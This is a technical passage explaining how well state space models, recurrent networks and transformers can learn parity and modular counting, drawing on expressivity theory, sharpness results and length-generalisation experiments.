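To measure these limits, Chung and colleagues trained models on strings whose length increased from 2 to 60 symbols, then tested them at lengths from 100 to 1,000. For each model and task, they tried 27 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. The table gives the longest length at which the best run was at least 90% accurate. An entry of 60 means the model learned the training lengths but failed at 100, and a dash means it did not complete the training. "Mamba, −1 to 1" is the version with the wider range.

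| Model | Parity, one layer | Parity, two layers | Counting modulo 6, one layer | Counting modulo 6, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 | – | 200 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 100 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Recurrent network with tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

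Several of the affine models handle parity up to the longest length tested, but of the models here, only the tanh network also does so for counting modulo 6. Mamba-3 can express both tasks, but its parity accuracy falls below 90% after a few hundred symbols. Unitary gates do not guarantee success either. One-layer AUSSMs with the best settings averaged 533 on parity over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 451, and two-layer ones never completed training.

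Parity scores are good partly because the task tolerates large errors. If $k$ states are spaced evenly around a circle, the readout is correct as long as the angle is off by less than $180/k$ degrees. The limit is 90 degrees for parity but only 30 for counting modulo 6. Chung and colleagues therefore consider parity a weak test of error correction.

Chung and colleagues also measured the errors directly, on a harder task involving permutations of three objects. They added a small random disturbance to the state at step 20 and tracked its size. In the tanh network, it shrank to about five millionths of its original size by step 1,000. In Mamba with the wider range, it was still 47% of its original size after 100 steps. They attribute this decrease to the general decay of the state, which also weakens the useful signal.

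They also compared the spread of the hidden states for one permutation with the distance between the averages for different permutations. The time at which the spread reached half that distance predicted how long a model stayed accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. This supports their explanation that errors build up gradually, but it does not show that every affine model must fail within a practical length. Sequences of 1,000 symbols are also too short to find the limit of the best parity models.

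### What training does to an exact solution

The sign-flip layer has no increment, while practical models always have one. Howe tested whether the increment reduces accuracy by training a one-layer model, whose transitions are exact reflections, on strings of 32 symbols. A single reflection per symbol is enough for parity. With an increment, median accuracy fell from 100% at position 32 to 50% at position 512. Without it, all five runs had perfect accuracy at position 512.

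The failing models had learned the right reflections. When Howe set the increment to zero after training and changed nothing else, all five parity models became correct at position 512. Howe also started some models at a hand-built exact solution with the increment set to zero. Training made the increment grow, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 50%. Howe suggests that training rewards more confident answers, which require a larger state, and that the increment can enlarge the state while reflections cannot.

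The models without an increment are still affine, so they cannot correct errors either. They stay accurate for longer because a reflection keeps the size of the state fixed and introduces very little error at each step. But this is a small study of one type of model. With two or four reflections per symbol, removing the increment after training repaired only one or two of the five parity models. Counting modulo 3 usually failed at position 512 even without an increment. In a language model, the increment also carries the content of the text, so it cannot simply be removed.

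### Learning state tracking from code

The experiments above give a model the correct state at every position during training. But language models learn by predicting the next token, and text rarely includes the underlying state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task closer to this setting. The training texts are Python sessions in which commands rearrange the values of five variables and occasional print statements show part of the result. The model has to track all the rearrangements to predict what a print statement will show.

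The models had 280 million parameters and were trained on sessions with up to 64 commands and at most 8 commands between print statements. The test sessions had 128 commands and 16 between print statements. DeltaNet with the range −1 to 1 tracked the variables reliably in all five runs, but neither the original DeltaNet nor a transformer did.

The trained DeltaNet also uses negative eigenvalues in the way the theory suggests. Siems and colleagues found one head (a part of a layer with its own state) that set $\beta$ close to 2 for most tokens, so it applied nearly exact reflections. When they restricted this head to eigenvalues between 0 and 1, the model's accuracy dropped sharply. The same restriction on any other head in that layer made no difference.

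Real programs are harder to follow because the text does not always show what happened. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability 1/2 and then prints one of them. Before the print statement, the model can do no better than give each order a probability of 1/2. The printed value rules out one order, so the model should set that order's probability to 0 and raise the other's from 1/2 to 1. Setting a probability to 0 is a linear operation, but rescaling the rest to sum to 1 is not, because the scaling factor depends on the current state.

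A linear layer can leave the rescaling to the readout, but then each random swap followed by a print statement halves the state. After ten rounds the state is 1/1024, which rounds to zero with 8 fractional bits. Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which the state shrinks exponentially under this natural way of storing probabilities. Models that track parity perfectly can therefore still lose track of a program, even if each of its hidden changes is only a single swap. A recurrent network with a nonlinear update can prevent the shrinkage by rescaling at every step.

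## Transformers and parity

A transformer moves information between positions through attention, rather than through a running state that a 1 could flip. Each position computes a score for every position it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The usual conversion, softmax, gives position $j$ the weight $e^{a_j}/\sum_i e^{a_i}$, where $a_j$ is its score. A feedforward network then processes the result at each position separately.

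Each term has little influence on an average of many terms. If all attention scores are equal and a string of $n$ symbols contains $k$ ones, the average of the bits is $k/n$. Flipping one bit changes this by $1/n$, which is 0.1 for 10 symbols and 0.0001 for 10,000. But every flip changes the parity, so the rest of the network has to change its output in response to a difference that shrinks as the string grows.

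### Early limits on attention

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that unequal scores do not remove this difficulty. With fixed weights, the vectors in the network have bounded size, so all scores lie between some $-A$ and $A$, and no position can receive an attention weight much above $e^{2A}/n$. Flipping a bit may change the vector at its own position a lot, but it changes the vector at every other position only by order $1/n$. The number of layers is fixed, so the change in the final output is also of order $1/n$.

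Hahn applied this to predicting the next symbol of strings that can end only after an even number of ones. As the strings get longer, the model's probabilities after even and odd counts become almost equal, and its loss approaches that of a guess that ignores the preceding symbols. This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999 are still on the correct sides of 1/2.

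Hahn proved that no transformer with hard attention, in which each position copies only from the position with the highest score, recognises parity at every length. This holds even with exact real numbers and any feedforward functions. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that they attract the attention of nearly every part of the network. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with the input length. If $c$ were 50 and we fixed 100 bits of a 1,000-bit string, at least 850 of the 900 free bits would have no effect on the answer, although flipping any of them changes the parity. Researchers used a similar method in the 1980s to show that parity is not in AC⁰.

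### A transformer that looks parity up

Softmax attention can recognise parity with perfect accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that does so. It places a marker at position 0, and $n$ counts the marker as well as the symbols. Each position $i$ carries two extra numbers, $i/n$ and $\cos(i\pi)$, which is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones. The network then works as follows:

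1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives $k/n$, and also obtains $1/n$ from the marker.
2. The feedforward network at position $i$ computes
$$\tfrac1n\big[\max(0,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,k-i) + \max(0,k-i+1)\big],$$
which is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second attention layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between their averages, $s$, is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if $k$ is even.

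The transformer uses its positions as a lookup table. It finds position $k$ and checks whether $k$ is odd or even. The table has one entry per position, so it grows with the input. An SSM's hidden state has a fixed width and provides no such table.

For even $n$, the size of $s$ is $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where the constant $c$ sets how heavily the heads weight their positions. With $c = 1$, the string 101 ($n = 4$, $k = 2$) gives $s \approx -0.095$. At $n = 1{,}000$, the size of $s$ is about 0.0000015, so the output probability is barely different from 1/2, as Hahn's result requires. With 8 fractional bits, $s$ would round to 0 even at $n = 28$.

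Chiang and Cholak restore the confidence with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$. They add a layer whose only non-zero entries are $s$ and $-s$. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the division gives these entries the same size however small $s$ is, and the output can be as confident as desired. Normalisation preserves the sign of $s$, which holds the parity, whereas in the SSM proof it removes the size of a growing count and the parity is lost. But implementations set $\varepsilon$ to a small positive number such as 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. Once $s^2$ is far below $\varepsilon$, the division no longer restores the size of the entries, and Hahn's limit applies again.

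The hand-built network classified strings of up to 1,000 symbols perfectly. But when Chiang and Cholak trained networks with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional features, none learned parity under any settings they tried. One reason is that the weights must be very precise. If the weight that computes $k/n$ is 0.1% too large, then at $k = 1{,}000$ the network looks up position 1,001 and gives the wrong answer.

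### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024) argue in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that every transformer that computes parity is fragile in this way. They measure a function by its average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. This is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt n$ for the majority of the bits, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

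Attention weakens the effect of each bit, so a transformer with high sensitivity has to amplify that effect, either with large weights or by dividing by a very small number in layer normalisation. For parity, the amplification needed grows without limit as strings get longer. The divisor in layer normalisation is small only if the entries of the vector being normalised are almost equal, and a slight change to the weights can move those entries further apart and remove most of the amplification.

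Hahn and Rofin define the sharpness $S_{\rho,n}$ as the average squared change in the output on strings of length $n$ when all weights except the positional encodings move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. For a transformer with $L$ layers of width $d$ that outputs 1 for even and −1 for odd, they prove

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ S_{\rho,n}\ \ge\ 1 - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ grows in proportion to the width. For wide networks the right-hand side is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. The order of the limits matters. At any fixed length, a small enough change to the weights does little harm, but for any given change, however small, there are strings long enough for it to ruin the answers. Training never reaches the exact weights, so a transformer that has learned parity on short strings should fail on longer ones.

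A recurrent network with a nonlinear update does not have this problem. In the tanh example from the previous section, changing the weight from 2 to 1.9 moves the states for "even" and "odd" slightly, but they stay apart at every length.

In Hahn and Rofin's experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of trained transformers rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. The theorem covers encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole string. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it carries over to decoders, which most language models use and in which a position cannot attend to later ones. The theorem describes the solutions, not the training process, so it makes training failures plausible but does not prove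 that training must fail.

### Transformers with a fixed number of bits

Chiang and Cholak's network has to distinguish $k/n$ from $(k+1)/n$, which takes more bits as $n$ grows. Transformers with a fixed number of bits are more limited. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) determines exactly which languages they can recognise if they use softmax attention, attend only to earlier positions and have no positional encodings. It shows that softmax at fixed precision gives only a bounded number of positions a weight above zero, so attention cannot average over a long string.

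These transformers recognise the languages definable in temporal logic with "previously" (meaning "at some earlier position") as its only operator. Equivalently, they recognise the languages of automata that never return to a state once they have left it. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain this by the fact that the transformer stores vectors for every symbol it reads in a cache and never removes any.

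The parity automaton returns to EVEN at every second 1. An automaton that never returns to a state it has left would need a new state for each additional 1, so with $m$ states it misclassifies some string of at most $m$ ones. These transformers also cannot recognise some star-free languages that a time-invariant SSM can, including $(01)^*$ and the set of strings that end in 1.

Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Across three learning rates and five random seeds, the best transformer reached 52.1% on parity, while an LSTM scored 100% in every run. The transformers reached 100% on all five languages that the theory allows and on none of the seven others. These results match the theory, but the rounding in the proof cannot have caused the failures, because the models used 32-bit numbers and attention could still cover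 all earlier positions at these lengths. The trained models apparently learn only solutions that would also work with fewer bits.

Positional encodings extend what a transformer can do, much as rotating gates do for a time-invariant SSM. Most current language models use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate parts of each vector by an angle proportional to its position. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* that if these rotations repeat with a fixed period, fixed-precision transformers gain exactly the modular predicates, so they can recognise $(11)^*$. A rational angle alone does not guarantee a fixed period, because the computer cannot store ever larger positions and may round the rotation differently each time. Their construction therefore uses a table of rotations, with one entry for each remainder when the position is divided by the period.

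Conventional RoPE is not periodic, because its fastest component rotates by one radian per position, which is an irrational fraction of a full turn. Jerad and colleagues trained transformers with seven versions of the conventional scheme, and none generalised to longer strings on $(11)^*$ or $(01)^*$. The periodic versions they constructed did generalise on languages that require modular predicates.

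Tracking the position does not help transformers compute parity, just as it does not help time-invariant layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites a more general result that transformers with a constant number of bits of precision can compute only functions in AC⁰, even if their width grows polynomially with the input length.

As with SSMs, the details of the arithmetic matter. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) notes that the order of the additions inside softmax can change the result. Where the computer rounds also determines whether tests on short strings can be conclusive. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that if the computer rounds inside attention as well as outside, two transformers of a given size that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree on all strings. That length can be exponential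 in the size of the model. One example is a single-layer transformer with $p$ bits that accepts only strings of at least $2^p$ symbols. If the computer does not round inside attention, no general method can compute such a length, even for two-layer transformers.

Henry and colleagues prove a related guarantee for learning from random samples, in which longer training strings can be exponentially more useful than additional strings. The guarantee assumes that some fixed-precision transformer computes the target function. No such transformer computes parity, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

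### Why TC⁰ does not explain the failure

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that log-precision SSMs with time-invariant or diagonal transitions are in TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve. Their result depends on the assumptions about evaluation order discussed earlier. Others had already placed transformers in TC⁰.

Parity is also in TC⁰. A circuit for $n$ bits can use $n$ gates, where gate $k$ outputs 1 if at least $k$ of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For 1011, the gates output 1, 1, 1 and 0. A last gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered gates. Here that gives $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$, so the number of ones is odd. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a neural network of this form in 1986.

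This circuit needs more gates for longer strings. TC⁰ allows this, but a model with fixed weights cannot provide it. Membership in TC⁰ therefore does not determine whether a model can compute parity, and the finer classes below separate the models better. All rows assume a fixed number of bits, and the SSM rows also assume floating-point-like arithmetic without the wrap-around and clamping tricks described earlier.

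| Model | Regular languages it recognises | $(11)^*$ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention, no positional encodings | Those described with "previously" alone | No | No |
| Softmax attention, periodic encodings | The same with modular predicates added | Yes | No |
| Unique hard attention, no positional encodings | Star-free | No | No |
| Selective SSM, non-negative gates | Star-free | No | No |
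| Time-invariant SSM | At least those described with "yesterday", "previously" and modular predicates | Yes | No, if all angles are rational and the readout is normalised |
| Recurrent network with a nonlinear update | All | Yes | Yes |

In unique hard attention, each position attends to exactly one other. Alsmann and colleagues compare the modular predicates of time-invariant layers to positional encodings, and the comparison also holds for stacks that mix time-invariant and selective layers. Adding positional encodings to unique hard attention extends the regular languages it can recognize from the star-free ones to all those in AC⁰, just as adding time-invariant layers to selective ones does.

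### A head-to-head test

Sarrof and colleagues compared Mamba with transformers on 27 formal languages. They trained Mamba on strings of 1 to 50 symbols and tested it on new strings of the same lengths and on lengths 51 to 100. A string counted as correct only if the model listed all possible next symbols, including the end of the string, at every position. They took the transformer scores from an earlier study by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) and followed its setup.

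| Language | Model | Lengths 1–50 | Lengths 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba, three layers | 91.15% | 16.7% |
| Parity | Transformer | 68.7% | 0% |
| $(aa)^*$ | Mamba | at most 4.2% | 0% |
| $(aa)^*$ | Transformer | 100% | 0% |

LSTMs scored 100% on all the languages at both ranges of lengths, so the training data were sufficient to learn them.

A string counts as correct only if every position is correct. If errors were independent, Mamba's 16.7% on strings of about 75 symbols would correspond to roughly 97.6% accuracy per position, and a model with 90% accuracy per position would get fewer than one such string in a thousand right. The transformer could therefore have scored 0% while getting most positions right. Mamba's scores are also consistent with the theorem that it cannot recognise parity, which implies only that it must fail at some length.

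For $(aa)^*$, each range has only 25 strings, and each string is the beginning of all the longer ones. A model that reads from left to right therefore gets every string right up to its first mistake and fails on all longer ones. Mamba's 4.2% is about one string, so it went wrong almost immediately. The transformer made no mistake up to length 50, but a single mistake soon after that would be enough to give it 0% on the longer strings. Since the input is always $a$, the transformer can only have used information about positions. It may have learned which of the first 50 positions are even without learning a rule that extends to later ones.

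Mamba did much better on parity than on $(aa)^*$, which is odd because a model that solved parity for all strings of up to 50 bits would also solve $(11)^*$, the same language with 1 in place of $a$, up to that length. The data may explain the difference. Random bit strings almost never consist only of ones, so the parity test includes almost none of the inputs used in the proof that Mamba fails. Parity also has far more distinct training strings than $(aa)^*$, which has only 25.

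This test included no time-invariant model. In theory, such a model should do well on $(aa)^*$ at every length by using the gate −1, but should fail on parity. The S4D experiment by Khavari and colleagues supports only the prediction about parity.

Mamba had perfect accuracy on the star-free languages, even at the longer lengths, while the transformers sometimes failed. The transformers generalised to longer strings better than Mamba did on languages that require an unlimited counter, such as $a^nb^n$.

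### Writing down intermediate steps

Transformers can learn parity well if they write down the running parity after each bit. For 1011, the steps are odd, odd, even, odd. Each step depends only on the new bit and the previous step, so its sensitivity does not grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to produce these steps and found that the sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits.

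Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive upper bounds on the error of an idealised learner that prefers small weights and flat minima. For parity, the bound grows linearly with input length if the model writes out intermediate steps and exponentially if it answers in one pass. Because these are only upper bounds, they show that writing out the steps makes a good guarantee possible, but not that learning in one pass must fail.

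According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with a constant number of bits of precision cannot compute parity even if it writes a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, because it stays in AC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts that transformers with log precision and polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

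The transformer also has to find the right two symbols at each step. Suppose it writes o for "odd" or e for "even" directly after each bit, so that a string of ones becomes 1o1e1o1e and so on. Li and Cotterell's result implies that a fixed-precision transformer without positional encodings eventually fails even in this format. On a repeating input, an automaton that never returns to a state it has left must at some point stop changing state, and the transformer then writes the same letter after every 1.

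A time-invariant SSM can do this task at every length. The next letter depends only on the current bit and the symbol just before it, which a layer with the gate 1/4 can recall. Writing the letter and reading it back adds a nonlinear step to the loop and replaces any slightly inaccurate internal value with an exact symbol, so errors do not build up. The impossibility result for time-invariant SSMs therefore applies only when the model must give the answer without writing intermediate symbols.
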